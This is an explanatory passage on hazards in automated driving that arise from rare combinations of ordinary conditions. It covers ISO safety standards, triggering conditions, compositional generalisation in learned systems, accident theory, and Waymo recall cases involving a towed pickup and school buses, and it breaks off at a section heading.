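# Rare combinations of conditions as a source of hazards in automated driving, and the limits of testing for them

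## How a driving system can be dangerous without a fault

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that do all of a vehicle's driving without human supervision, within stated limits on where and when it may operate. Driverless taxis use such systems, as do some private cars on motorways. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) uses the term only for levels 3 to 5 of the industry's 0-to-5 scale of driving automation. Level 3 requires a person to be ready to take over on request, but levels 4 and 5 do not. At levels 1 and 2, which include adaptive cruise control and lane centring, a human driver watches the road throughout.

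An automated driving system can steer or brake dangerously even when every component works as designed, because conditions on the road can expose a weakness in the design. Often it takes several conditions together to do this. A given system may handle a wet road, a low sun, a sharp bend and a stopped lorry separately, but fail when it meets all four at once. Such a combination may be so rare that testers never see it, yet a large fleet that drives for years may well encounter it.

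### From sensors to steering

*Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020), a study for the US road safety regulator, describes a generic motorway system of this kind. Cameras detect lane markings and help to classify objects. Radar measures each object's distance, direction and speed. Satellite positioning and maps locate the vehicle on the road network. Many driverless taxis also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software merges these readings into one model of the surroundings, prediction software estimates where each road user will go next, and planning software works out a path and a speed. A controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking.

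*Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) specifies one such planner. Every 50 milliseconds it receives a fresh map and a list of nearby objects, with a prediction of their movements over the next six seconds. It then has 30 milliseconds to solve an optimisation problem that rewards progress along the road and penalises drifting from the lane centre, coming close to obstacles and jerky control. The specification allows the planner to treat its inputs as current and correct. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means the planner can produce a sound plan from wrong information about the road. Newer systems often merge several of these stages into large neural networks trained on recorded driving, which makes it harder to find where an error entered.

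People call a driving system a black box for two reasons. The first is that the manufacturer keeps the software and its internal records private, so regulators and researchers can judge the vehicle only by its inputs and outputs. Even a supplier may know only certain aspects of the system that will contain its component, as Conrad and Schildbach note. The second is that a neural network's behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that no engineer wrote, and even someone with full access to the weights can't tell from reading them what the network will do with a new image. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes two ways in which learned components go wrong: they can react unpredictably to events unlike those in their training, and they can treat similar inputs inconsistently. Inconsistency is the bigger problem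 for testers, because passing a test is then weaker evidence that the system will handle similar cases.

### Malfunction and insufficiency

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It deals with random hardware failures, such as a memory chip that stops working, and systematic failures, such as a programming error present in every copy of the software. A failure results from a fault, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software vendor's glossary, defines as an abnormal condition that can cause a component to fail. The underlying assumption is that the function would be safe if it worked as intended. The first edition (ISO, 2011) made this explicit by excluding the "nominal performance" of systems, with adaptive cruise control as an example, and part 9 of the second edition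 (ISO, 2018) kept the exclusion.

That leaves a gap, because a system can be dangerous without a fault. Suppose an automatic emergency brake on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard. No hardware has failed, and the code may follow its specification exactly. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), uses this example. It covers risk from functional insufficiencies, which are weaknesses in a system that is working as built. An insufficiency may lie in the specification, as when the designers never provided for an uncommon road sign, or in performance, as when a sensor has limited range or a computer has limited speed. The standard has some legal weight. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports that the United Nations regulation on automated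 lane keeping requires auditors to be competent in the standard, and that German rules accept compliance with it as a state-of-the-art safety assessment.

The distinction between malfunction and insufficiency is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that insufficiencies could be regarded as systematic faults, but separates them because they call for different remedies. Two problems in Conrad and Schildbach's planner would look the same to a bystander but are classified differently. If the planner's optimisation software returns a false status report, they class that as a software fault and leave it to ISO 26262. If the software correctly reports that it ran out of time before finding a drivable path, the cause is limited computing performance rather than a malfunction.

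In both standards, harm means injury to people and excludes damage to property. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Hazardous behaviour is vehicle behaviour that can lead to harm, whether or not harm follows. For example, braking hard for a road sign is hazardous behaviour even when nobody is driving behind. Putze and colleagues stress that omissions also count, and failing to slow down is among the most common examples.

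A scenario describes a sequence of events on the road and the conditions during it. In ISO's definition, a scenario is made up of scenes, which are snapshots of the road, the weather and everyone present. A scene can also include the state of the vehicle itself, such as its tyre pressure, which then counts as one of the scenario's conditions.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to drive. Conrad and Schildbach give an example for a German motorway: no pedestrians or bicycles, air temperature between −20 and +50 °C, wind below about 74 km/h, curves banked by no more than 8 degrees, a tyre friction coefficient from 0.15 (roughly an icy road) to 1.2, and speeds up to 130 km/h. Each limit applies to one condition by itself. An icy curve banked at 8 degrees, at −20 °C and in wind just under 74 km/h, is therefore inside the domain, even though it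 is at the edge of four limits at once and no one may have examined that combination.

### A radar, a curve and a slower car

A triggering condition is a situation on the road that exposes a weakness in the system. ISO defines it as a "specific condition of a scenario that serves as an initiator" for a system reaction that contributes to hazardous behaviour. Conrad and Schildbach give the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for curved roads. The triggering condition is a slower vehicle ahead in the same lane on a curve. The radar detects that vehicle late, so the car brakes late and hits it.

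A car *s* metres ahead along a curve of radius *R* lies *s*/(2*R*) radians off the radar's axis. A beam that reaches an angle θ to either side will miss the car until *s* has shrunk to 2*R*θ. For example, if the beam reaches 4 degrees (0.07 radians) to either side and the curve has a radius of 400 metres, the car enters the beam at about 56 metres. On a straight road, the same radar might have found it at 150 metres or more.

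Whether 56 metres is enough depends on the other car's speed. If the automated car is doing 100 km/h and the car ahead is doing 30 km/h, then with half a second's delay and ordinary firm braking of 3 metres per second squared, the automated car needs about 73 metres to match the slower speed, which is more than it has. If the car ahead is doing 80 km/h, 8 metres is enough. The hazard therefore requires both the curve and the slow car, because the automated car could slow down in time for normal traffic on the curve or for a slow car on a straight road. An emergency brake that doubled the deceleration would also prevent this crash, because the automated car would need only about 41 metres, provided it has such a brake and the brake does not depend on the same late detection for anything more.

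In ISO's terms, the narrow field of view is an insufficiency in one element. When the slow car on the curve activates it, the radar's output is deficient because its object list has a gap. The whole vehicle then behaves hazardously by braking late, which creates a hazard because it closes too fast on the car in front. Harm follows if nobody avoids the collision. Conrad and Schildbach's cruise control is a level 2 function, so a driver is supposed to be watching and might brake in time. An automated driving system has no supervising driver to do this.

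The chain can also stop early if a camera covers the area that the radar misses, because the late radar detection may then never affect the vehicle's behaviour. But according to Becker and colleagues, glare can defeat a forward camera in good weather and well inside the operational design domain. If the sun is also low on the curve, both sensors may miss the slow car. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that becomes hazardous only together with weaknesses in other elements. Redundant sensors are a good defence against single conditions, so the hazards that remain tend to need several conditions at once.

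ISO's definition of a triggering condition uses the singular, but a note to it allows for multiple conditions that develop gradually and lead to hazardous behaviour. The definitions of both kinds of insufficiency include the phrase "one or more triggering conditions". ISO also says that misuse by a driver can be part of a triggering condition, but that other conditions of the scenario are needed to complete it. FAME's *Triggering condition* (2025), an entry in a European taxonomy of automated mobility, uses the plural.

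In practice, an analysis can cover less than the definition does. Expósito Jiménez, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions*, analysed an emergency brake on a robot vehicle that stops for static objects but does not steer around them. One of their triggers, heavy snow, already combines two measurements, visibility below 0.5 km and precipitation above 5 mm per hour. In the first round, though, they added only one trigger at a time to a dry road in clear weather, so that the cause of any hazard would be easy to identify. This is sensible for diagnosis, but it would miss a case in which rain slightly lengthens the stopping distance, fog slightly shortens the lidar's range, and only the two together use up the safety margin.

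### Where the definitions go in a circle

Putze and colleagues reviewed ISO 21448 term by term and found that its central terms are not defined coherently. Neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", and its meaning can't be worked out from the surrounding terms because ISO explains hazards, triggering conditions and insufficiencies by reference to it. The definition of a scenario relies on the word "situation", which ISO also leaves undefined, although the research paper from which ISO adapted the definition did not use that word. A "hazardous event" is either a moment in time or a combination of circumstances, depending on the standard.

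The proposed correction is a modest one that starts with harm, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and defines hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. The other terms then follow in order.

One of the inconsistencies matters for quantifying risk. ISO separates the probability of meeting a triggering condition ("occurrence") from "exposure", for which it inherits a definition written for component failures. Putze and colleagues redefine exposure as being in a scenario where the hazard could cause harm. In plainer and wider use, exposure is how often, per mile or per hour, a system meets a given condition or combination of conditions, which covers both occurrence and exposure in the narrower sense.

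Their deeper objection is that ISO equates the intended functionality with the specified functionality. What society demands, what the engineers meant and what they wrote down can all differ, and clearer definitions will not change that.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Area 1 holds known scenarios that are not hazardous, area 2 known hazardous ones, area 3 unknown hazardous ones, and area 4 unknown ones that are not hazardous. The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3.

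Scenarios move between the areas as work proceeds, although nobody deliberately looks for those in area 4. The slow car on the curve sits in area 3 until somebody notices the radar's weakness. Analysis, simulation or a drive on the road may reveal it, and the scenario then moves to area 2. The manufacturer can fit a radar with a wider field of view or bar the system from sharp curves, and the scenario moves to area 1 once tests have shown that the remedy works. Becker and colleagues, who interviewed specialists about this process, describe a useful exchange between methods, in which a road test reveals a new type of scenario by chance and engineers then simulate variations of it.

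The same specialists agreed that area 3 is unlikely ever to be empty. One reason is that known conditions can combine into unknown scenarios. Engineers know about curves, slow cars and low sun, but a scenario with all three can still be unknown because nobody has examined how the system responds to them together. "Unknown" also means unknown to the developers at a given time, so a software update can add unknown scenarios by creating a new weakness.

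ISO allows some scenarios to remain in area 3. According to Putze and colleagues, it requires the remaining risk to be lower than a stated acceptance criterion, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to particular road users. Risk is the right kind of target because one scenario that occurs every day can matter more than a thousand that each occur once a century. But it is hard to check whether a system meets this requirement. One of ISO's examples of suitable evidence is an endurance run of a given number of hours without hazardous behaviour. The number of hours needed depends on how often the hazardous scenarios occur, and nobody has directly counted how often those in area 3 do.

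## What makes a combination of conditions rare and hazardous

A rare hazardous combination has two separate properties. The first is low joint exposure, meaning the system seldom meets all the conditions at once. The second is interaction, meaning the system fails far more often when the conditions coincide than its handling of each one separately would suggest.

A hazard that testing misses usually involves conditions that rarely occur together and that interact. Every drive includes many combinations that no car has encountered before, such as a certain cloud above a certain parked van, but nearly all are harmless because the conditions have no effect on each other. A slow car on a curve does involve an interaction, because a radar with a narrow field of view detects the car too late, but this situation is so common that road tests would probably reveal the problem.

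### How often conditions coincide

Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in a companion piece to *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation*, describe a situation with an icy road, a low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway. Each of these is ordinary. Suppose that the ice, the sun and the traffic each hold for 1% of a system's driving time. The share of time in which all three hold is

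P(ice, sun and traffic) = P(ice) × P(sun, given ice) × P(traffic, given ice and sun).

Suppose ice, low sun and heavy traffic are each present during 1% of driving time. If the conditions are independent, all three occur together during 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one millionth, of driving time. But if the sun is low during 20% of icy driving, and traffic is heavy during 50% of the driving that has both ice and low sun, the result is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.5, or one thousandth. The three 1% figures alone are compatible with any overlap from zero, if two of the conditions never occur together, to 1%, if all three always do.

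If 1,000 cars each drive ten hours a day, one-thousandth of the fleet's daily driving time is ten hours, and one-millionth is 36 seconds.

This kind of dependence is normal on roads because conditions share causes. A winter morning can bring ice, low sun and commuter traffic together. Conditions can also affect many cars at once. Koopman, Kane and Black mention blizzards, which affect every vehicle in a region, and Halloween, when pedestrians everywhere look unusual on the same evening. An annual average doesn't show this clustering, which matters because a manufacturer may be counting on the first failure to lead to a repair before many others follow, while a whole fleet might meet the same combination within hours.

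Safety engineers have previously made the mistake of multiplying probabilities without checking whether the events are independent. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a review of lessons from industrial disasters, describes how organisations assume that each component has a low probability of failure, multiply these probabilities, and then ignore the tiny result.

### What the conditions do together

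Divide driving into one-minute stretches, and suppose that a system's chance of failure in each stretch is as follows.

| Conditions present | Chance of failure per minute |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in a million |
| Any one | 2 in a million |
| Any two | 4 in a million |
| All three | 1 in 10 |

Each condition alone doubles the risk, and any two together quadruple it, so someone who had seen only the first three rows would predict 8 in a million for the last. The true figure is 12,500 times higher. Adding the separate increases instead of multiplying them gives a prediction of 4 in a million for all three. The choice between adding and multiplying is a matter of convention and can determine whether a small interaction appears, but an interaction this large appears with either method.

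Engineers learn almost nothing about the hazard of ice, low sun and heavy traffic together by testing each condition alone. If they run 100,000 one-minute tests of each, they should expect 0.6 failures in total and have a 55% chance of seeing none. A million tests of each would yield about two failures per condition, which is too few to distinguish from the one failure expected in a million tests with none of the conditions. Engineers who knew to combine all three would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure in 30 tests.

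The hazard's importance depends on the joint exposure. If the three conditions coincide for one minute in a million, they add one failure in ten million minutes (0.1 × 0.000001), a tenth of the baseline risk. If they coincide for one minute in a thousand, they add one failure in ten thousand minutes, and about 99% of all failures then occur in 0.1% of the driving. An engineer who wrongly assumed that the conditions were independent would dismiss the main source of danger as negligible.

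*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (2025) makes a version of the same calculation for a vehicle that might detect a hazard late and whose driving policy, the part that decides what to do, might then fail. In one set of experiments, the policy's failure rate ranged from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ after timely detection and from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ after late detection. Late detection was so rare in the model that its rarity offset the higher failure rate, though the paper notes that this result depends on the chosen parameters. The result is a fair reason not to investigate every interaction, but only for someone with a sound estimate of how often late detection and policy failure coincide.

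### Edge cases, outliers and faults

People in the industry usually call such situations "edge cases" or "corner cases", but they also use both terms for other things. Koopman, Kane and Black define a corner case as a combination of normal operating conditions. They count it as an edge case only if it is infrequent and the combination affects the system's behaviour in a new way. If the system can handle ice, sun, traffic and a pedestrian together without special design work, the situation is only a corner case. Their concept of an edge case is close to the definition by joint exposure and interaction, but it also includes single oddities, such as a unique road sign. In addition, a situation stops being an edge case once the developers have identified and handled it, whereas joint exposure and interaction don't depend on what the developers know.

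*Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024) reports another convention, in which an edge case is an extreme value of one variable, such as exceptionally low visibility. A corner case is then a combination of individually normal conditions, such as moderate rain, a curve, dense traffic and sudden braking. The survey covers both because other researchers often use the terms interchangeably. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, applies "corner case" to unexpected events and to the highest-risk data in general. So when a company attributes a crash to an edge case, a reader cannot tell from the phrase alone whether the car met a strange object or a strange combination of familiar ones.

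The methods that testers use to find problems with single rare objects and extreme values don't work for combinations of conditions that are each common and moderate. A tester can find a problem with a rare object by showing the system that object. The safety researcher Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, recalls stop signs at naval air stations that tell drivers to give way to jet fighters, and a tester would need only one such sign. A tester can find a problem with an extreme value by varying one quantity, for example by thickening the fog until the system fails.

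Koopman gives an example with a pedestrian, a pole and a stop sign, all of which any decent training set contains. If a person is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay where it is until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow". The correct behaviour depends on how the objects relate to each other, so conditions can interact by changing what the car should do as well as by affecting how well its sensors work.

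Novelty is a separate property that depends on what a system has encountered before, rather than on how often something occurs on the road. A new input need not be extreme. Koopman imagines training data with one cluster of dry days and another of wet days. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters, but a damp road after rain lies between them, and the system may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet. A new thing also need not stay rare. Rahmani and colleagues mention e-scooters, which were a novelty when they first appeared in traffic. They also note that an unusual object far from the road is an anomaly but poses no challenge to the car.

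A hardware fault is in principle the easiest to distinguish from a hazardous combination of conditions, because replacing the broken part fixes it. Replacing parts with identical new ones would not remove a hazardous combination, unless one of its conditions was the state of the old parts, such as slightly worn tyres.

### Why ordinary conditions interact in a learned system

A learned system may have been trained on many examples of each condition but few of the conditions together. Even very large datasets have this problem. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) reports that LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned images, has few or no examples of many plausible attribute-object pairs, such as a melted apple.

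In one experiment, researchers trained neural networks on simple pictures with two labelled features, then tested them on combinations missing from the training data. With three digits and three colours, for example, there are nine combinations, and the training data included six. The network scored nearly 100% on those six, but its accuracy at recognising the digit fell by about 78% on the other three, although every digit and every colour had appeared in training. Adding more pictures of the same combinations hardly helped. In a version with only three combinations in training, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations after the number of pictures was quadrupled. Accuracy did improve when the training data included more combinations, and once it covered over three quarters of those possible, accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets.

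The networks that did well had learned to represent a picture as a sum, with one vector (a list of numbers) for each feature:

u(red, seven) = u(red) + u(seven).

In such a representation the two features do not interact. A network that has learned "red" from other digits and "seven" from other colours can recognise a red seven even if its training data contained none. Uselis and colleagues proved that if the representation has exactly this form and the vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each feature value are enough to learn all the others. Large pretrained networks such as CLIP only partly had this structure.

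The experiments used pictures of single objects rather than traffic scenes, so these figures can't be read as failure rates for cars. The experiments favored the networks, however, because the researchers selected the version of each that scored best on the test itself. A network can evidently learn to handle two conditions separately and still fail when they occur together, and more driving on the same kinds of road may not fix this. The network's design also matters. Camposampiero and Barbiero (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, trained more than 5,000 vision models and developed a type of network that improved accuracy by 23% over the baselines, though they still regard unknown combinations of known concepts as a key open challenge.

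Road scenes are harder than coloured digits because the number of objects and the relations between them also vary. *Relational Structural Causal Models* (2026) argues that driving systems therefore can't avoid new combinations, and that research has paid relatively little attention to how they perform on unseen combinations of objects. *Fail2Drive* (2026) provides some evidence from simulated driving. The scores of four driving models fell by 53.6% on average in situations that required unfamiliar behaviour, such as waiting at a completely blocked road. The models had learned to recognise the objects in a scene but not how to respond to them in combination. At one blocked road, a model called TransFuser++ correctly perceived a vehicle but predicted full-speed driving and crashed. When unsure, the models usually followed the lane as they had in training.

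Errors can also grow as they pass from one component to the next. In *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Naziri and Stocco (2025) took simulated drives that had ended safely, altered the type or steering of a nearby vehicle, and reran the critical seconds. With Apollo, a driving system made of separate modules, this produced 30 new failures, including 21 collisions with objects such as walls, poles and benches. After another vehicle edged into Apollo's lane, the planner chose a sharp path around it, the controller overcorrected, and the car began to weave. The weaving could grow until the car left its lane and hit an object that the perception software had not reliably detected. A better controller or better perception might have prevented the collision.

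Naziri and Stocco also compared encounters that led to collisions with those that did not, and concluded that failures "rarely stemmed from a single extreme factor". In one scenario, collisions arose from encounters that had originally looked safe, with over 150 metres between the vehicles and a time to collision of more than 1,482 seconds. This is weaker evidence that conditions interact than it seems, because the analysis used only distance, relative speed and time to collision. Time to collision is roughly distance divided by closing speed, so the three were bound to appear in combination. Depending on the scenario, between 59% and 88% of the encounters that the statistical model flagged as dangerous did not lead to a collision.

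Rules with competing priorities are another source of interaction. A car should stop when it can't proceed safely and should keep out of the way of emergency crews, and it can usually do both. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) describes a case in which a vehicle's precautionary stop interfered with a time-critical emergency, although the vehicle hit nothing. Perception can contain a similar conflict. Koopman asks how a car will respond to a student with a large stop sign printed on a T-shirt, since detecting the sign might override detecting the pedestrian. A test in which only one of the two rules applies can't show which one the car will follow when they conflict.

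### Perrow and Leveson on interacting parts

The idea that accidents arise from interactions is much older than automated driving. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry, describes the theory sociologist Charles Perrow developed from the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Four failures led to that accident. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone, but together the failures produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators' trained responses made the situation worse.

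Perrow held that such accidents are inevitable, and in that sense "normal", in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an interactively complex system as one whose parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that people can't immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part rapidly affects others. Perrow concluded that society should abandon, scale back or completely redesign such systems if they could kill hundreds of people at once.

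Perrow and the engineer Nancy Leveson both attribute accidents to interactions, but Perrow's accidents begin with failures, even if these are small. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that no part needs to fail. Their example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, an effect engineers expected. The software treated the signal as a landing, as its specification implied it should, and shut the engines down too early. The legs, the software and the engines all met their requirements. Leveson's model fits functional insufficiencies in cars better than Perrow's, because a planner that works correctly can still act on a radar's object list that is missing an object.

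They also disagree about whether such accidents are inevitable. Leveson and colleagues point out that Perrow classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining, which ranks low on his chart, has historically been very dangerous. One problem is that he classified whole industries, although designs within an industry differ. Perrow conceded that he might have inferred how complex a system was from how often it had accidents, which would make the theory circular.

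Dulac and colleagues add that Perrow considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy, and was right that it can backfire. In 1966 a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor as a safety feature broke off, blocked the coolant and caused a partial meltdown. But designers can also remove a hazard, simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic control is safe largely because it keeps aircraft far apart and divides the sky into sectors that hardly affect one another.

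Leveson has the stronger case on inevitability, since the accident record doesn't fit Perrow's chart. But her remedies are harder to apply to roads. An air traffic controller can separate two aircraft, but a car manufacturer can't separate ice from low sun or keep pedestrians out of heavy traffic. It can only make the car less sensitive to the combination, slow it down, or keep it off the road when the conditions might coincide. Even slowing or stopping isn't always safe. Leveson and colleagues observe that the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier may abort a landing, because that leads to a safe state and conflicts with no other critical goal. At a busy airport, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Similarly, a driverless car that stops can block an ambulance.

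Perrow's use of "interaction" also differs from the statistical one. His interactive complexity depends partly on what people understand, so a plant becomes less complex in his sense as its engineers learn about it. In the numerical example above, by contrast, the chance of failure stays at 1 in 10 after a tester discovers it, until someone changes the system or keeps it away from the combination.

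A combination of conditions can be rare and still be well known to the people responsible for it. Kroll and colleagues warn against using either theory as an excuse. They argue that people knew of the hazards behind disasters such as Bhopal and Challenger beforehand and did not act, and they call it a common misconception that these disasters were freak results of unforeseeable interactions. Perrow's theory is consistent with this view. According to *Accidents, Normal*, both disasters resulted from large, avoidable mistakes and were not true system accidents.

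### Whether any crash can be called a rare combination

Every crash is a rare combination of conditions if it is described in enough detail. Including the colour of a nearby van, the driver's name and the exact time, for example, can make a crash unique. If investigators record 20 conditions at the scene, they can choose among 1,140 different sets of three, all of which were present. Selecting one of these sets after the crash does not explain why it happened.

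Koopman later defined an edge case as anything under-represented in a system's training data, and added that a vehicle without an equipment defect has by definition met an edge case whenever it makes a mistake. This serves his purpose of stopping companies from dismissing a crash because the situation was unusual. But it also means that no mistake could count against the claim that edge cases cause mistakes, so the claim can't be used to predict anything.

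To avoid hindsight, engineers would list the conditions and their thresholds before looking at the outcomes, for example a friction coefficient below 0.3 or a sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. They would then name a combination, measure how often the system failed in new encounters with it, and remove one condition at a time to see whether the failure rate changed. In the example above, removing the ice lowers the chance of failure from 1 in 10 to 4 in a million, so the ice belongs in the description. Removing the grey van leaves the chance at 1 in 10, so the van is an irrelevant detail that makes the description rarer without changing the failure rate. New encounters can also provide evidence against a claimed failure rate. If the true rate were 1 in 10, a run of 30 encounters without a failure would have only a 4% chance of occurring.

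This requires data about occasions when nothing went wrong, which accident investigations rarely collect. *Accidents, Normal* describes how investigators usually find conditions A and B at a plant after an accident and blame them, but nobody looks at the plants that had A and B and no accident. Some unrecognised condition C may have made the difference. Knowing the outcome can also change what inspectors see. US safety inspectors declared a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia very safe shortly before a toxic release there, then returned afterwards and called it an accident waiting to happen.

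An accident can sometimes be compared with similar events that did not become catastrophes. After the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. The other conditions at Bhopal, which the entry says must include things like the wind direction and an unwarned population nearby, had not been present. The count is much better evidence that the catastrophe required a combination of conditions than the Bhopal accident alone, but with only one catastrophe, it can't show which of the other conditions were essential.

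According to *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if it coincides with a particular set of worst-case conditions in the environment. Engineers can list such states in advance, for example "too close to the vehicle ahead to stop", without predicting every route to them. The list doesn't show which combinations of weather, traffic and software will put the car in such a state, but it establishes what counts as dangerous before a crash happens.

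### One cause behind many combinations

A long list of rare combinations may also have a single cause. Koopman's team once tested a perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training had included neither rain nor construction zones. Its logged failures might have included a pedestrian in a raincoat on a wet evening and a worker in a high-visibility jacket beside a lane closure. Both would have come from the same weakness, which did not depend on an interaction between conditions. Testing the system with a person in yellow on a dry, empty street would have been enough to reveal it.

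A common cause can also make several parts fail at once. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one vehicle in 1,000. If their misses are independent, both sensors miss the same vehicle one time in a million. But if wet snow that also covers the radar causes a tenth of the camera's misses, both miss the same vehicle at least one time in 10,000. The space shuttle Challenger had a second O-ring, a rubber seal, in case the first one failed. According to Leveson and colleagues, the first ring's failure led to the second's, and confidence in the spare had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

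This objection is right about many individual cases, and it is a good reason to group failures by cause before counting them. Combinations still matter, however, even when several conditions share a cause. Snow may blind both sensors, but the car crashes only if there is also something in front of it and too little time to stop. A winter morning may explain why ice, sun and traffic coincide in the example, but not why the system handles any two of them and fails with all three.

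Engineers can check a proposed common cause by repairing it. If yellow clothing explains the failures in rain and at roadworks, retraining the perception system on people in yellow should fix both. It should also fix failures that nobody used in designing the repair, such as failing to detect a cyclist in a yellow jacket. If the retrained system detects the cyclist by day but not at dusk on a wet road, yellow clothing was not the whole explanation, and the engineers also have to vary the light and the road surface together.

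## What recall and investigation records show

Safety recalls provide a public check on some suspected causes of hazardous behaviour. A company names a cause, changes the system and puts its vehicles back on the road, and later records show whether the behaviour stopped. Six American cases since 2023 are documented well enough to examine this way. Five involve Waymo's driverless taxis, and one involves a Tesla system that a human driver supervises.

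The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a "Part 573" report with NHTSA, which publishes it. Any statement in the report about the cause is the manufacturer's own. When outsiders can't inspect how a system works, this report is often the only public account of what went wrong inside it. NHTSA can also open a preliminary evaluation of a possible defect, or a recall query if it doubts that an earlier remedy worked. Opening either one is not a finding against the company. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents and recommends changes but does not regulate.

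Waymo owns all the cars its recalls cover, so a Waymo recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars drive. The company has sometimes finished the update before filing the recall report.

### A towed pickup in Phoenix

On 11 December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards. The pickup was angled across a centre turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither Waymo car had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

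Waymo explained the collisions in February 2024, when it recalled the software on 444 cars. It said the software predicted the pickup's movement incorrectly because the pickup and the tow truck persistently pointed in different directions. A vehicle's orientation usually indicates where it will go next, but a towed vehicle follows the tow truck. The hazard required a pickup that faced backwards and stayed at an angle across two lanes while being towed near a Waymo car.

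The second collision was much more likely than the first, because any other car with the same software that met the pickup in a similar position would probably misread it as the first car had. Human drivers would have varied more in how they reacted.

Waymo updated its fleet between 20 December 2023 and 12 January 2024. Road driving provides little evidence of whether the fix worked, because the cars rarely encounter a pickup towed in this way. If the fleet encountered one such pickup a year, two years without a collision would mean only two successful encounters. Replaying the recorded encounter in simulation, with variations in angle and speed, would be a stronger test.

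### A school bus and a software release

American school buses have flashing red lights and a stop arm, which is a folding stop sign on the side of the bus. Drivers must generally stop while children get on or off, and on an undivided road this applies to traffic in both directions.

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The cars had a long-standing feature that kept them from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car out of the way.

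Neither part had to malfunction for this to happen. The courtesy feature worked as its designers intended, and the new prediction method may well have been better on average. But when the new method wrongly indicated that the car was in the way, the old feature responded with an illegal and dangerous manoeuvre. According to Waymo, the behaviour had never appeared with the earlier prediction method. The software itself can therefore be the source of a condition, as ISO's definition of a scene allows, and an engineer who listed only the weather, the road and the traffic would have missed this one.

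Waymo's evidence for this cause is plausible but incomplete. The new release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, soon after American schools reopened, so the cars were meeting far more school buses than in July. Illegal passes would probably have risen even with unchanged software. Waymo could separate the two effects by comparing illegal passes per school bus met in the autumn and the previous spring, or by replaying the same recorded encounters with the old and new software. In its report, Waymo mentions an analysis of "increased rates" of such events but doesn't describe any comparison of this kind.

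The first event Waymo attributes to this behaviour happened on 22 September, roughly a week after the release became widespread. A car slowed to 5 mph (8 km/h) for a school bus and went on before the stop arm had folded back. Waymo found this event through its own monitoring. A news report documented an incident in Atlanta on the same date, which prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. In NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car arrives from a side street, stops, and then steers around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing close to children getting off. The two accounts share a date but differ on whether the car stopped, so they may describe one event or two.

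Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. NHTSA inferred from this mileage that earlier incidents of the same kind were likely. If Waymo is right about the cause, though, most of those miles provide little evidence about the risk, because the cars drove them before the software release that created the hazard.

### How many passes, and out of how many encounters

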